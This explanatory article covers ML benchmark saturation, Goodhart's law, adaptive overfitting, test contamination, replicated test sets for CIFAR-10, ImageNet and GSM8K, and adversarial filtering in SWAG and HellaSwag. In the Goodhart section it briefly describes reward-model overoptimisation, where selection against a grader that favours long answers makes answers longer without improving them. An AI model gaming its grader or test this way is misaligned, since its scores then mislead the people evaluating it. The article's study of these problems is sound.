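# Benchmark saturation, replacement and adversarial data collection in machine learning evaluation

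## What a benchmark measures and how it stops measuring

A machine learning benchmark is a shared set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare systems. The tasks may be photographs to label, questions to answer or faults to repair in a program, and the score is often just the percentage of right answers. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 110 critical studies, traces the word to land surveying, where a bench mark was a groove that supported a levelling rod and gave surveyors a reference point for heights.

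*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes benchmarks as the "iron rule" of the field, because researchers accept a new method largely when it beats the best earlier result. Companies also use benchmarks in advertising, and several provisions of the European Union's AI Act rely on them. Yet many benchmarks stop being useful within months or a few years. The best systems all score near the top, their ranking comes to mean little, and someone publishes a harder test.

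### Training, development and test data

*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) reduces the method to splitting the data in two, letting developers do whatever they like with one part, and ranking their systems on the other. In practice, the data are usually split into three parts. A system learns from the training data. Developers use the development data, often called validation data, to make choices such as which of ten versions to keep. Test data come last, and they are a held-out test if they were used neither to train the system nor to guide choices about it.

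Researchers hold data out because a system could store its training examples and look up the answers. It would then be perfect on those examples and useless on any outside the training data.

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions drawn at random from a much larger stock, and a system gets 800 right. The best estimate of its accuracy on the whole stock is 80%. The standard error, which measures how much such a score typically varies by chance, is √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the accuracy and n is the number of questions. Here that is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points, so the true accuracy is probably within 2.5 points of 80%.

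That calculation rests on two conditions. The system must not depend on the particular questions in the test, and the questions must be drawn from the kind people care about. Developers worry about the first condition but often forget the second. Eriksson and colleagues retell a case from medical imaging in which a model found collapsed lungs in X-rays with high accuracy. The model was actually detecting chest drains, the tubes doctors use to treat a collapsed lung, because most of the positive images showed one. Without the images that contained drains, performance fell by over 20%. The original score may have been an accurate estimate for more images from the same source, but it was a bad guide to patients who had not yet been diagnosed and so had no drain.

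This gap between the kind of data a system was trained on and the kind it is later used on is called distribution shift. It matters for safety as well as for medicine. Companies use safety classifiers, models that label text as harmful or harmless, to filter what people send to a chatbot or what the chatbot answers. A classifier trained on blunt, one-line requests may do well on similar requests but poorly on a request presented as part of a story.

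### The life of one benchmark

Suppose a university group publishes a benchmark called LeaseTest, with 1,000 multiple-choice questions about rental contracts. Each question has four options, so guessing yields 25%. At release, the best system gets 41% and a panel of housing lawyers gets 94%.

In the first year the top score climbs to 63%. Developers notice that their systems misread double negatives and fix the problem, as the university group hoped they would. In the second year the top score reaches 85%, companies quote LeaseTest in their launch announcements, and students paste its questions into online forums. By the end of the third year the top five systems score between 94.6% and 95.8%. Each score has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so chance could easily account for the order of the five. LeaseTest is now saturated, which means that the top systems score near the ceiling and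 their results no longer show which is best.

If the same five systems had clustered at 70%, this would be called stagnation, meaning that the top systems score well below the ceiling but too close together to rank.

Readers of a ranking often cannot check for either condition because the people who report scores leave out the uncertainty. Eriksson and colleagues cite an analysis of 24 prominent language-model benchmarks, in which no more than ten had repeated evaluations or reported statistical significance.

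So the group builds a replacement. It could hire specialists to write harder questions. It could also use adversarial data collection, in which people write examples that a particular model gets wrong and other people get right. Adversarial filtering is cheaper because an algorithm searches a large set of candidate questions and keeps only those that a particular model finds hard. Or the group could run a dynamic benchmark, whose questions it replaces or extends over time. Suppose it hires specialists and releases LeaseTest 2. The best system scores 38% at first, and then scores start rising again.

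### Five explanations of a high score

A system that scores 95.8% on the original LeaseTest may really be good at reading rental contracts. If so, it would do about as well on fresh questions and on the contracts that tenants bring to a tenants' association.

Another explanation is adaptive overfitting, meaning gains that come from repeatedly choosing models by their score on the same test set. Suppose a team has 100 versions of a system, each with a true accuracy of 80%. Their scores will vary by chance, and if the chance errors are independent, the highest will be about 83%. The team keeps that version and reports a three-point gain, although its true accuracy is still 80%. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) illustrates the problem with a cartoon in which enough colours of jelly bean are tested for a link with acne that one eventually passes the usual statistical threshold.

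The best-known evidence on how much damage repeated use of a test set does in practice is reassuring. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) examined over a hundred competitions on Kaggle, a platform where contestants repeatedly submit systems against a public ranking. A separate test set, used only once, decided the final order. The paper compared the two rankings and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. But a popular benchmark may guide choices for years after a competition would have ended, so the result does not rule out overfitting on every benchmark.

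Contamination, a cruder problem, is the presence of test questions or answers in a system's training data. It can happen unintentionally, because developers gather text from the same internet where people post the questions. The clearest symptom is a sharp drop in performance on questions published after a certain date. Eriksson and colleagues report that Narayanan and Kapoor tried GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, on problems from Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests. The model regularly solved easy problems that had appeared before 5 September 2021 but none of the later ones. Outsiders rarely get the information they need to check for contamination directly. In another study that Eriksson and colleagues cite, developers had reported the overlap between training and test data for only 9 of 30 models.

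Developers can also optimise for the metric, improving whatever earns points. Suppose LeaseTest's question writers tended to make the correct option the longest one, as writers of multiple-choice questions are prone to do. A system that learns to favour long options gains points without reading contracts any better. New questions from the same writers would expose contamination and adaptive overfitting, which both depend on the particular items in the test, but they would not expose this shortcut, because the correct options would still tend to be the longest.

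Eriksson and colleagues note that careless annotation skews benchmark scores. If 40 of the 1,000 LeaseTest keys are wrong, a system that answers every question correctly scores only 96%. The five systems between 94.6% and 95.8% are then practically at the ceiling, and a score of 98% is suspicious. A system with that score can have earned at most 960 points on the correctly keyed questions, so at least 20 of its 980 points come from matching wrong keys. It may have guessed some of them, learned the annotators' habitual mistakes, or been exposed to the key.

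### Goodhart's law

Economists encountered a version of this problem before machine learning researchers did. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), the economist Charles Goodhart recalls how central banks in the early 1970s set money supply targets to control inflation. Each country picked the measure of money that had so far tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns looked worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked, in what he meant as a "humorous, throwaway line", that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

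Other people took Goodhart's law seriously. Hoskin's *The 'awful idea of accountability'* (1996) stated it as the law "that every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The most familiar wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which Goodhart credits to Marilyn Strathern, whose *'Improving ratings'* (1997) dealt with audit in British universities.

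Strathern's sentence is more absolute than the evidence warrants. A safer reading of Goodhart's law for benchmarks is that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that how much less depends on the gap between the measure and the true goal, particularly on how often that gap is extremely large. They distinguish a weak law, under which further optimisation is useless for the goal, from a strong law, under which it does harm. Harm is more likely when the gap is long-tailed, meaning that extreme discrepancies are not so rare.

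*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the failures by mechanism, and each of its four variants has a counterpart in the history of LeaseTest.

Regressional Goodhart is the simplest form of Goodhart's law. The measure equals the goal plus noise, so selecting the highest score also selects for noise. Suppose the true accuracies of the competing systems are normally distributed around 80% with a standard deviation of 2 points, and sampling error has a standard deviation of 1.26 points. The best estimate of the true accuracy of a system that scores 85% is then 80 + 5 × 4/(4 + 1.6), or about 83.6%. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest variant to beat, since Bayes' rule supplies the correction. Manheim and Garrabrant insist that it is unavoidable. Both are right in a sense, because the correction gives a sound estimate for the winner but cannot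 show which contenders were lucky.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes a measure into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind is stronger than the instrument can withstand. A saturated benchmark fails similarly. Higher LeaseTest scores went with better help for tenants between 40% and 70%, but above 95% the systems differ mostly in how they handle garbled questions.

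In causal Goodhart, somebody acts on the score, or on something connected to it, in a way that breaks its link with the goal. For example, a teacher who drills pupils in exam technique raises their marks without increasing their knowledge. The long options in LeaseTest are another example. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a similar case, in which a model that grades answers has learned that longer answers tend to be better, because informative answers are usually long. Selecting hard for high grades then makes the answers longer without improving them.

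Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. The university group wants to know which system reads contracts best, but a vendor wants first place, so it might pay people to write ten thousand questions in the style of LeaseTest and train on those, or secretly train on the test itself. Manheim and Garrabrant compare such responses to a story from colonial India, possibly a legend, in which the British authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect it.

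### From training target to held-out test

A training target is a test, or data made to resemble it, that developers train on or tune their models towards. Whether a benchmark is a training target or a held-out test depends on how a developer used it, so the same benchmark can be a training target for one company and a held-out test for another. The table ranks these uses, and a good score is more informative for those nearer the bottom.

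| Use of the test | What the developer did with LeaseTest | What a good score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the test items | Put the 1,000 questions and answers into the training data | The system can reproduce those answers |
| Training on look-alike data | Trained on new questions in the same style | The system can handle that style of question; the skill may go no further |
| Tuning on the score | Trained on other data, but kept whichever version scored best | Rough accuracy on such questions, with an upward bias that tends to grow with the number of versions tried |
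| Held-out test of the same kind | Ran the finished system on unseen questions from the same authors | Accuracy on such questions, within sampling error |
| Held-out test of a different kind | Ran the finished system on real contracts and tenants' own queries | The skill carries over to that other kind of data |

Training on look-alike data does not spoil a held-out test of the same kind, but the score is a valid estimate only of performance on that kind of question. If the look-alike questions cover everything that tenants will ask, the developer has taught the system its job. Only a held-out test of a different kind can show whether this is so. A lower score there may just mean that the new questions are harder, so a fair comparison would check whether people, or systems that had never trained towards LeaseTest, drop as far.

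A test can become a target without anyone deciding to make it one. LeaseTest might be a held-out test for everyone in its first year. In its second year, developers might start checking the score before choosing a model version. Later, someone might commission practice questions, and eventually a web crawl might collect the original test questions.

Saturation is not bad in itself. A postal service that wants a machine to read handwritten postcodes can test the candidates on a random sample of its own envelopes that the developers have never seen. If every machine reads 99.9% of them correctly, the test has saturated, and the postal service can buy the cheapest one. Similarly, if the top systems on LeaseTest also do well on real contracts, tenants have several systems that can read a lease, even though researchers can no longer use the benchmark to rank them.

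## Rebuilt test sets for CIFAR-10, ImageNet and GSM8K

If developers have fitted their systems to the particular questions in a benchmark, the systems should do worse on new questions of the same kind. Researchers can check this by building a second test set the same way as the first and running the existing systems on it. They have done this for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photographs that dominated image recognition research in the 2010s, and for GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems for language models.

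### How far repeated testing can distort a score

Suppose a research group scores k models on n test items and fixes its list of models before seeing any result. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from a standard bound for this case. The probability that at least one of the k scores misses the model's true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2k·exp(−2ε²n). Setting that expression equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives

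ε = √(ln(2k/δ) / (2n)).

With 10,000 items, 1,000 models and δ = 0.05, ln(40,000) is about 10.6 and ε is about 0.023, so there is a 95% chance that all 1,000 scores lie within 2.3 points of their true values. The formula gives 1.4 points for a single model and only 3.0 for a million models, because k is inside a logarithm.

The bound no longer holds if the group uses its scores to decide what to try next. Its later models then depend on the test items, and in the worst case the error grows like √(k/n). For the same numbers, that is 0.32, or about 32 percentage points. The expression leaves out a constant factor, so this figure is only the rough size of the worst-case error.

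Blum and Hardt demonstrate the danger with an attack that involves no machine learning. In a hypothetical competition with 10,000 yes-or-no questions, the organiser hides the answers but reports the score of every submission. A contestant submits 1,000 lists of coin flips, which each score about 50%, some a little more and some a little less. The contestant discards the lists that scored below 50% and answers each question by a majority vote of the rest. The remaining lists average only about 50.4%, but a vote among 500 of them combines their small advantages and scores about 57%. Reversing every answer in the bad lists instead of discarding them raises the score to about 60%, but either method would still do no better than chance on questions outside the test.

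Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on a competition with 12,000 labels, of which 4,000 determined the public score. The public score became strongly biased, while accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed near 50%.

Blum and Hardt's Ladder algorithm restricts what contestants can learn from the leaderboard. The organiser records the best score so far. If a new submission beats it by more than a set margin, the organiser publishes the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin. Otherwise the organiser repeats the old best score. A contestant who submits lists of random guesses therefore learns very little from most submissions, and each lucky list raises the score that the next one must beat. Blum and Hardt prove that, for k submissions and a test set of n examples, the leaderboard's error is at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), so the number of submissions affects this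 bound only through a logarithm.

The guarantee covers only the best score so far, not the score of every submission. Blum and Hardt chose this weaker goal because earlier work had shown that, under a standard assumption about computational hardness, no efficient method can accurately score many more than n² submissions chosen in response to earlier scores. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest, and the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle had. Because that contest had shown little overfitting, the replay shows that the Ladder does little harm to a leaderboard when overfitting is low. The evidence that it stops a dishonest contestant comes from the simulation and the proof.

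The simplest version of the Ladder also assumes that each contestant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy rises roughly in proportion to the number of accounts a contestant has.

The Ladder belongs to adaptive data analysis, the study of what analysts can still conclude from data when each question depends on earlier answers. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) inspired Blum and Hardt. It proposes adding noise to the reported results, which in the worst case lets analysts ask roughly the square of the number of questions that exact results would allow. A follow-up, *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), lets analysts use the training data freely but consult the held-out data only through an algorithm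 that limits what they learn.

### New photographs for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

For almost ten years, researchers tuned image classifiers on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test photographs and published whichever did best. If this reuse had caused as much overfitting as it can in the worst case, much of the decade's reported progress would not have carried over to new photographs.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for CIFAR-10, in which systems sort tiny photographs into ten classes, in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018). They found that accuracy dropped by 4% to 10% across a broad range of deep learning models. They extended the experiment to ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019).

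The researchers followed the original recipes as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they went back to Tiny Images, the larger collection that the original photographs came from, and matched the keywords behind each class. Two graduate students on the project did the job of the original paid student labellers and selected 2,000 photographs. For ImageNet, the researchers searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for images uploaded around the same time as the originals. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, then looked at grids of 48 photographs and picked out those that showed, say, a goldfish. At least ten workers judged each photograph, and the share who picked it is called its selection frequency. The researchers chose 10,000 photographs for the final ImageNet test set, ten per class, so that the selection frequencies in each class matched those of the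 original photographs.

Every model did worse on the new photographs. The table shows a few of the models, including AlexNet, the neural network that started the deep learning boom in image recognition in 2012, and random features, an older technique.

| Benchmark | Model | Original test (%) | New test (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment (best) | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 |
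| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 93.0 | 84.9 | 8.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet (best on the original) | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |

These drops are too large to be due to chance, since a score on 10,000 photographs is accurate to within about one point. The remaining explanations are adaptive overfitting and some difference between the old and new photographs.

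Recht and colleagues separated the two by comparing models of different ages. Newer models came out of more rounds of tuning on the same test set, so if tuning had inflated the scores, the newest models should have fallen furthest. Instead, they fell least. The ranking hardly changed either. PNASNet went from first place to third on ImageNet, and AlexNet stayed in 64th. A straight line predicted the new scores well:

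- CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7
- ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

Under the second formula, a model that scores 70% on the original ImageNet test scores 57.5% on the new one, and a model that scores 80% on the original scores 68.6%. A 10-point gain on the original test therefore corresponds to a gain of about 11 points on the new one.

This is good evidence that the progress was real, but it does not rule out every kind of adaptive overfitting. Recht and colleagues point out that tuning might have inflated every model's score by about the same amount, in which case all the scores would drop equally on the new test set and the ranking would stay the same. Detecting this would require a second test set drawn at random from the same pool as the first and kept hidden for years, and they knew of none for either benchmark.

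Recht et al. suspected that the choice of photographs had caused the drop in accuracy, so they assembled two more ImageNet test sets from the same pool of candidates, favouring photographs that more workers had picked. When they took only photographs with a selection frequency of at least 70%, the average drop shrank from 11.8 points to 3.2. When they took the ten most frequently picked photographs in each class, models scored 2.1 points higher than on the original test. As far as a manual review could tell, the labels in all three sets were correct, yet scores differed by about 14 points between sets, roughly the gap between the weakest and strongest neural networks developed after AlexNet. A classifier's accuracy on ImageNet therefore reflects how the photographs were picked almost as much as it reflects the classifier.

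### A flaw in the replication

The matched test set should still have been as easy as the original if its photographs had the same selection frequencies. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the frequencies differed.

Ten or so votes give only a rough estimate of how often workers in general would pick a photograph. Suppose eight out of ten workers pick a photograph as a goldfish. If it came straight from a Flickr search, where poor matches are common, its true selection frequency is probably below 80%. If it came from ImageNet, whose creators had already removed most poor matches, its true frequency is probably higher. Treating the two as equals therefore puts a slightly worse photograph into the new test set. This is an example of regressional Goodhart, and repeating it thousands of times makes the whole set harder.

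Engstrom and colleagues also give a simplified model of the effect. If n workers judge each photograph, a share n/(n+α+β) of the new test set follows the intended distribution of selection frequencies, and the rest follows the distribution of the unfiltered Flickr photographs, whose shape α and β describe. This second share shrinks as n grows but never reaches zero. With α = β = 2, the values in their illustration, and ten workers, it would be two sevenths.

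Engstrom and colleagues collected fresh votes from 40 workers per photograph and found an average selection frequency of 80.7% for the new set, against 85.2% for the original. Recht and colleagues had earlier found a seemingly reassuring 73% for the new photographs against 71% for the old, but their comparison relied on the same votes used to select the photographs.

Their workers were better paid and more carefully screened, which may be why both averages rose. To check whether this had created the gap, they repeated the selection using the original votes, with five per photograph instead of ten. Noisier estimates should make the new test harder, and the average drop grew from 12 points to 14.

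After correcting for the bias, they estimated that only 3.6 points (plus or minus 1.5) of the original 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. They suspect that a fuller correction would shrink the unexplained part further, because their model doesn't account for some workers being more willing than others to pick any photograph.

The correction makes the classifiers look more robust, but it also weakens part of the case against adaptive overfitting. In their analysis, the slope of the line between old and new scores fell from 1.13 to 1.01 (± 0.09), so newer ImageNet models no longer clearly lose less accuracy on the new test set than older ones. Still, a slope near 1 means that each point gained on the old photographs came with about one point on the new ones. If most of the gains had come from luck on the old test set, the slope would have been far lower.

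### Why practice is milder than the worst case

No one can be entirely sure that the items in a rebuilt test match the original ones. Kaggle competitions usually avoid this problem by splitting the test items at random into a public set for the running ranking and a private set for the final one. Roelofs and colleagues could therefore treat the difference between a submission's two scores as a fairly direct measure of adaptive overfitting.

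*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* examines in detail 34 competitions scored by accuracy, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In all but one, the public and private scores rose together and stayed close to equal. The exception was a contest in which robots had to recognise floor surfaces, and its organisers confirmed that they had not properly randomised the data split.

Overfitting should be worst among the leaders, so the researchers also examined the top 10% of submissions separately. Among the four largest competitions, the clearest sign of overfitting was in a contest to predict purchases for the insurer Allstate, where the leaders' public scores were about one point too high. In a speech recognition contest, the leaders' public scores were too low by about the same amount. Statistical tests found more large gaps than chance would produce, especially among the leaders,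 so some overfitting probably occurred. But with nearly 200,000 test items, as in the Allstate contest, even a trivial gap is statistically significant.

The serious failures had ordinary causes, such as small samples. One competition used brain recordings from only seven people, and another had only 90 items in its public test. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* concludes that a mismatch between test data and later data may be a more pressing problem than repeated use of a test. The ImageNet experiments also suggest this.

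The results were mild partly because ordinary researchers do not behave like the coin-flipping contestant. Blum and Hardt note that a researcher who checks only whether a new model clearly beats the previous best is in effect following the Ladder.

Similarity between models also limits the overfitting caused by reusing a test set. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared the answers of 66 ImageNet models pair by pair. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of photographs, compared with the 62% expected if they had made their mistakes independently. All 66 models were right on 27.8% of the photographs, and all 66 were wrong on 4.7%.

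Choosing among models can exploit luck only where their answers differ. The attack on the leaderboard works because 1,000 lists of coin flips happen to be right on different questions. If a team tries 1,000 variants that give nearly the same answers, luck raises or lowers their scores together, so the best variant has little advantage over the rest.

Mania and colleagues calculated how many models can be tested on ImageNet's 50,000 test photographs with all their scores within one percentage point of the truth, with 95% probability. The ordinary bound guarantees this for about 257,000 models with an average accuracy of 75.6%. Accounting for the measured similarity between models raises the number about fourfold. It rises to about 100 million if one also assumes that some photographs are easy for every model and that mistakes on the rest are independent, although the independence assumption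 is not strictly true of real ImageNet models.

These figures apply to models chosen in advance, which is the easier case. For models chosen in response to earlier scores, Mania and colleagues prove a better bound than √(k/n) only if the possible models are similar enough. They found high similarity when they ran such a search, using a program that designs neural networks for CIFAR-10 by trying many candidates. Its 20 highest-scoring designs matched on 97.6% of photographs. Similarity between models is thus a plausible reason why image benchmarks lasted so long, but they left open whether models are also similar outside image classification.

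### New arithmetic problems for language models

Image classifiers learned from a separate training set, so a test photograph could influence a model only by affecting which version its developers kept, mainly through test scores. Language models' training data may also contain test questions, and the ImageNet results provide little evidence about this kind of contamination.

In 2021, OpenAI released GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 word problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. It became a standard test of mathematical reasoning. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that produces data for training and testing AI systems, commissioned a new set of 1,205 problems called GSM1k.

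Human annotators wrote every problem without help from a language model. Each annotator saw three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones that needed a similar number of steps. Other annotators then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem where the two answers differed. This left 1,419 of 2,108 problems, of which 1,375 passed a further quality check. The team then removed 170 so that the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K.

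The ImageNet replication had shown how easily a new test can turn out harder than the old one. Here the last matching step was safer, because the size of an answer is known exactly, whereas a selection frequency is only an estimate. The number of steps is a cruder guide to difficulty, so the team tried several other comparisons:

- Annotators saw four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem and tried to spot the odd one out. They succeeded 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.
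- Fourteen people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.07 on GSM8K and 4.36 on GSM1k, so the new problems were, if anything, slightly easier.
- Two older language models, trained only on text from before GSM8K existed, did about equally well on both sets.

Zhang and colleagues tested the models between April and July 2024. The largest drops in accuracy were about 8%. Almost every version of Phi, Microsoft's family of small models, and of the French company Mistral's models did worse on the new problems. Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama did too, to a lesser extent. The leading GPT, Gemini and Claude models at the time showed little or no drop, and several Claude models did slightly better on GSM1k. Some lesser-known models near the top of a public leaderboard for open models lost substantial accuracy, which Zhang and colleagues describe as evidence of Goodhart's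 law.

Even models that scored lower on the new problems than on GSM8K could do arithmetic. Phi-2's score fell by 6%, which suggests that its GSM8K score overstated its ability, but it still solved over half of the new problems, about as many as a Llama model more than 25 times its size.

To find out whether memorisation caused the drops, the team measured how probable each model found the text of the GSM8K test. A language model works by assigning a probability to each next piece of text, and it tends to assign higher probabilities to passages it has seen in training. For each test problem, the team computed

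(1/c) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where the xᵢ are the successive pieces of the problem and c is its length in characters. Dividing by the length allows a fair comparison between models that cut text into pieces differently. If contamination were the whole story, the models that found GSM8K most familiar would also show the largest drops.

The two measures were loosely related. The main text gives a rank correlation of 0.36, where 1 would mean that both measures put the models in exactly the same order. The abstract gives 0.36 as the square of the correlation, which would make the relationship noticeably stronger. Either way, something else explains much of the variation.

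The probability a model assigned to the GSM8K text did not always predict how much its score dropped on the rebuilt test. Llemma, a mathematics model with public training data, assigned the text a high probability, and its training data contained a handful of GSM8K problems, yet its score barely dropped. Math-Shepherd, a Mistral model, had one of the largest drops, though it did not assign the text an especially high probability. Its developers trained it with a second model that graded individual solution steps, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that these grades leaked information about how to solve the GSM8K problems. They also suggest that developers may have collected training data similar to GSM8K, or kept whichever version of a model scored best on it.

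Training data similar to GSM8K can explain a lower score on GSM1k only if the data are closer to the GSM8K questions than GSM1k is. Training on school arithmetic in general would raise scores on both tests, so a model with no drop may still have trained heavily on this kind of problem.

Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for why the leading models' scores held up. Their developers may have removed test questions from the training data more carefully, or the models may have become good enough to solve new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. The researchers lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large, the strongest Mistral model, was the only one from that company whose score did not drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

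The highest-scoring models should also show smaller drops because they have less to gain from memorisation. A memorised answer raises a score only if the model would otherwise have got the question wrong. A model that can solve 95% of new problems can gain at most five points by memorising the old ones, whereas a model that can solve 60% can gain up to 40. A small drop in a very strong model is therefore weak evidence that its training data were clean. The same applies to any benchmark near saturation, including the coding tests that later had contamination problems.

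Scale AI kept GSM1k private so that it would not leak too. Testing commercial models still required sending the problems to the companies that ran them, so the team held back a few extra problems in case the others leaked. It promised to publish the whole set by June 2025, or sooner if three independently developed open models reached 95% on it, since by then school arithmetic would probably be too easy to distinguish between new models. In June 2024, the best models already scored above 95% on GSM8K.

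## SWAG to HellaSwag and GLUE to SuperGLUE

Researchers who replace a saturated benchmark want a harder test of the same skill, whereas Scale AI wanted GSM1k to be exactly as hard as GSM8K. In 2018 and 2019, two groups tried to build harder tests of language understanding. In SWAG and its successor HellaSwag, a system picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, and an algorithm selects wrong answers that a model mistakes for right ones. GLUE and SuperGLUE average a system's scores over several existing tasks, and SuperGLUE's creators looked for harder tasks.

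| Benchmark | Released | Human score (%) | Best system at release (%) | When systems caught up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAG | August 2018 | 88.0 | 59.2 | Almost, within about two months (over 86) |
| HellaSwag | May 2019 | 95.6 | 47.3 | Almost, in March 2023 (95.3) |
| GLUE | April 2018 | 87.1 | 70.0 | By early July 2019 (88.4) |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | 89.8 | 71.5 | 29 December 2020 (89.9) |

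### Clues in the wording

SWAG grew out of natural language inference, a task in which a system reads one sentence, the premise, and decides whether a second sentence follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. To build large datasets cheaply, researchers pay workers to write a sentence of each kind for a given premise. The workers fall into habits, as an example in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) shows. The premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The worker contradicted this by writing that she is not taking money for her sticks. For the sentence that follows from the premise, the worker dropped the details and wrote that there are at least three people on the dock.

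Workers often use "not" to write contradictions, so a system can learn to answer "contradiction" whenever it sees the word, without reading the premise. Patterns like this, left behind by the method of collecting data, are called annotation artefacts. They let a model find the right answer without the skill the test is meant to measure. The long correct options in LeaseTest were another example.

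*SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) cites a simple word-counting classifier that correctly labelled 67% of the sentence pairs in one popular dataset while seeing only the second sentence of each. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.3%.

### How adversarial filtering works

Zellers and his co-workers tried to remove these clues automatically. Each SWAG question starts with the beginning of a scene, taken from video captions, and the correct ending comes from the caption that actually followed. A language model writes the wrong endings, and adversarial filtering selects among them in four steps:

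1. The language model writes 1,023 different endings for each question. Nine of them become the question's current wrong endings.
2. The program splits the questions at random, 80% to 20%. On the larger part it trains a discriminator, a model that tries to tell real endings from generated ones.
3. The discriminator scores the endings in the smaller part by how real they look. If it scores a wrong ending below the real one, that ending is easy. The program replaces up to two easy endings per question with unused ones that score higher.
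4. The program makes a new random split, trains the discriminator again, and repeats until its accuracy stops falling.

In one SWAG question, a woman on stage takes a seat at the piano, and in the real ending she nervously sets her fingers on the keys. Suppose the discriminator gives the real ending a score of 0.60 and one of the nine wrong endings, "piano the her sits of", a score of 0.05. The program replaces that wrong ending with "smiles with someone as the music plays", which scores 0.65. The new ending is grammatical and mentions music, so later discriminators may not reject it either.

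That ending did appear in the published question. In one of the other two wrong endings, the woman sits on a bench while her sister plays with a doll, and in the other she watches dancers from the crowd. A person can rule out the last one because the woman is on stage, but nothing in its wording shows that it is wrong.

Over many rounds, the discriminator's accuracy fell from about 60% to nearly chance. Paid workers then checked the surviving endings and removed any that were gibberish or seemed better than the real one. The best existing system scored 59.2% on the finished test, while a majority vote of five workers scored 88%.

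The discriminator combined four small models that used only stylistic features, such as an ending's length and its common words. Zellers and colleagues warned that subtler artefacts probably remained and suggested repeating the process later with better models.

### Why SWAG fell to BERT

Two months later, Google researchers released BERT, a language model trained on books and Wikipedia that could be fine-tuned, or trained further, on examples of a particular task. It soon scored over 86% on SWAG. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned and tested BERT on damaged versions of the SWAG questions to find out how it had scored so well.

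BERT scored 86.7% on complete SWAG questions. It still scored 74.8% when given only the four endings, without the beginning of the scene. Keeping the beginning but shuffling the words within each ending lowered its score by less than 10 points. Even with the beginning removed and the words shuffled, BERT scored 60.4%, more than the best earlier system had scored on complete questions. Much of its success therefore came from distinguishing human wording from machine wording.

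The filter had missed these differences because its discriminator could not detect them. Filtering removes only the clues that the filtering model can detect, so a later model that detects more can use those that remain.

Making SWAG difficult for BERT would have required a better text generator as well as a better discriminator. When the researchers reran the filter with BERT-Large, a larger version of BERT, as the discriminator, its accuracy on endings from SWAG's language model never fell below roughly 75%. That language model generated too few endings that BERT would misclassify as human-written. With endings from GPT, an early OpenAI language model, BERT's accuracy dropped below 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

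### HellaSwag and its limits

HellaSwag therefore used GPT to write the wrong endings and BERT-Large as the discriminator. It also added passages from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles, whose endings are longer than video captions and so give a language model more chances to write something absurd. One wrong ending is that a driver should stop at a red light for no more than two seconds. People notice such mistakes, but BERT starts to detect them too if the endings are too long. After filtering, BERT's accuracy settled at about 40% for two-sentence endings and 50% for three-sentence ones, so the researchers used two-sentence endings.

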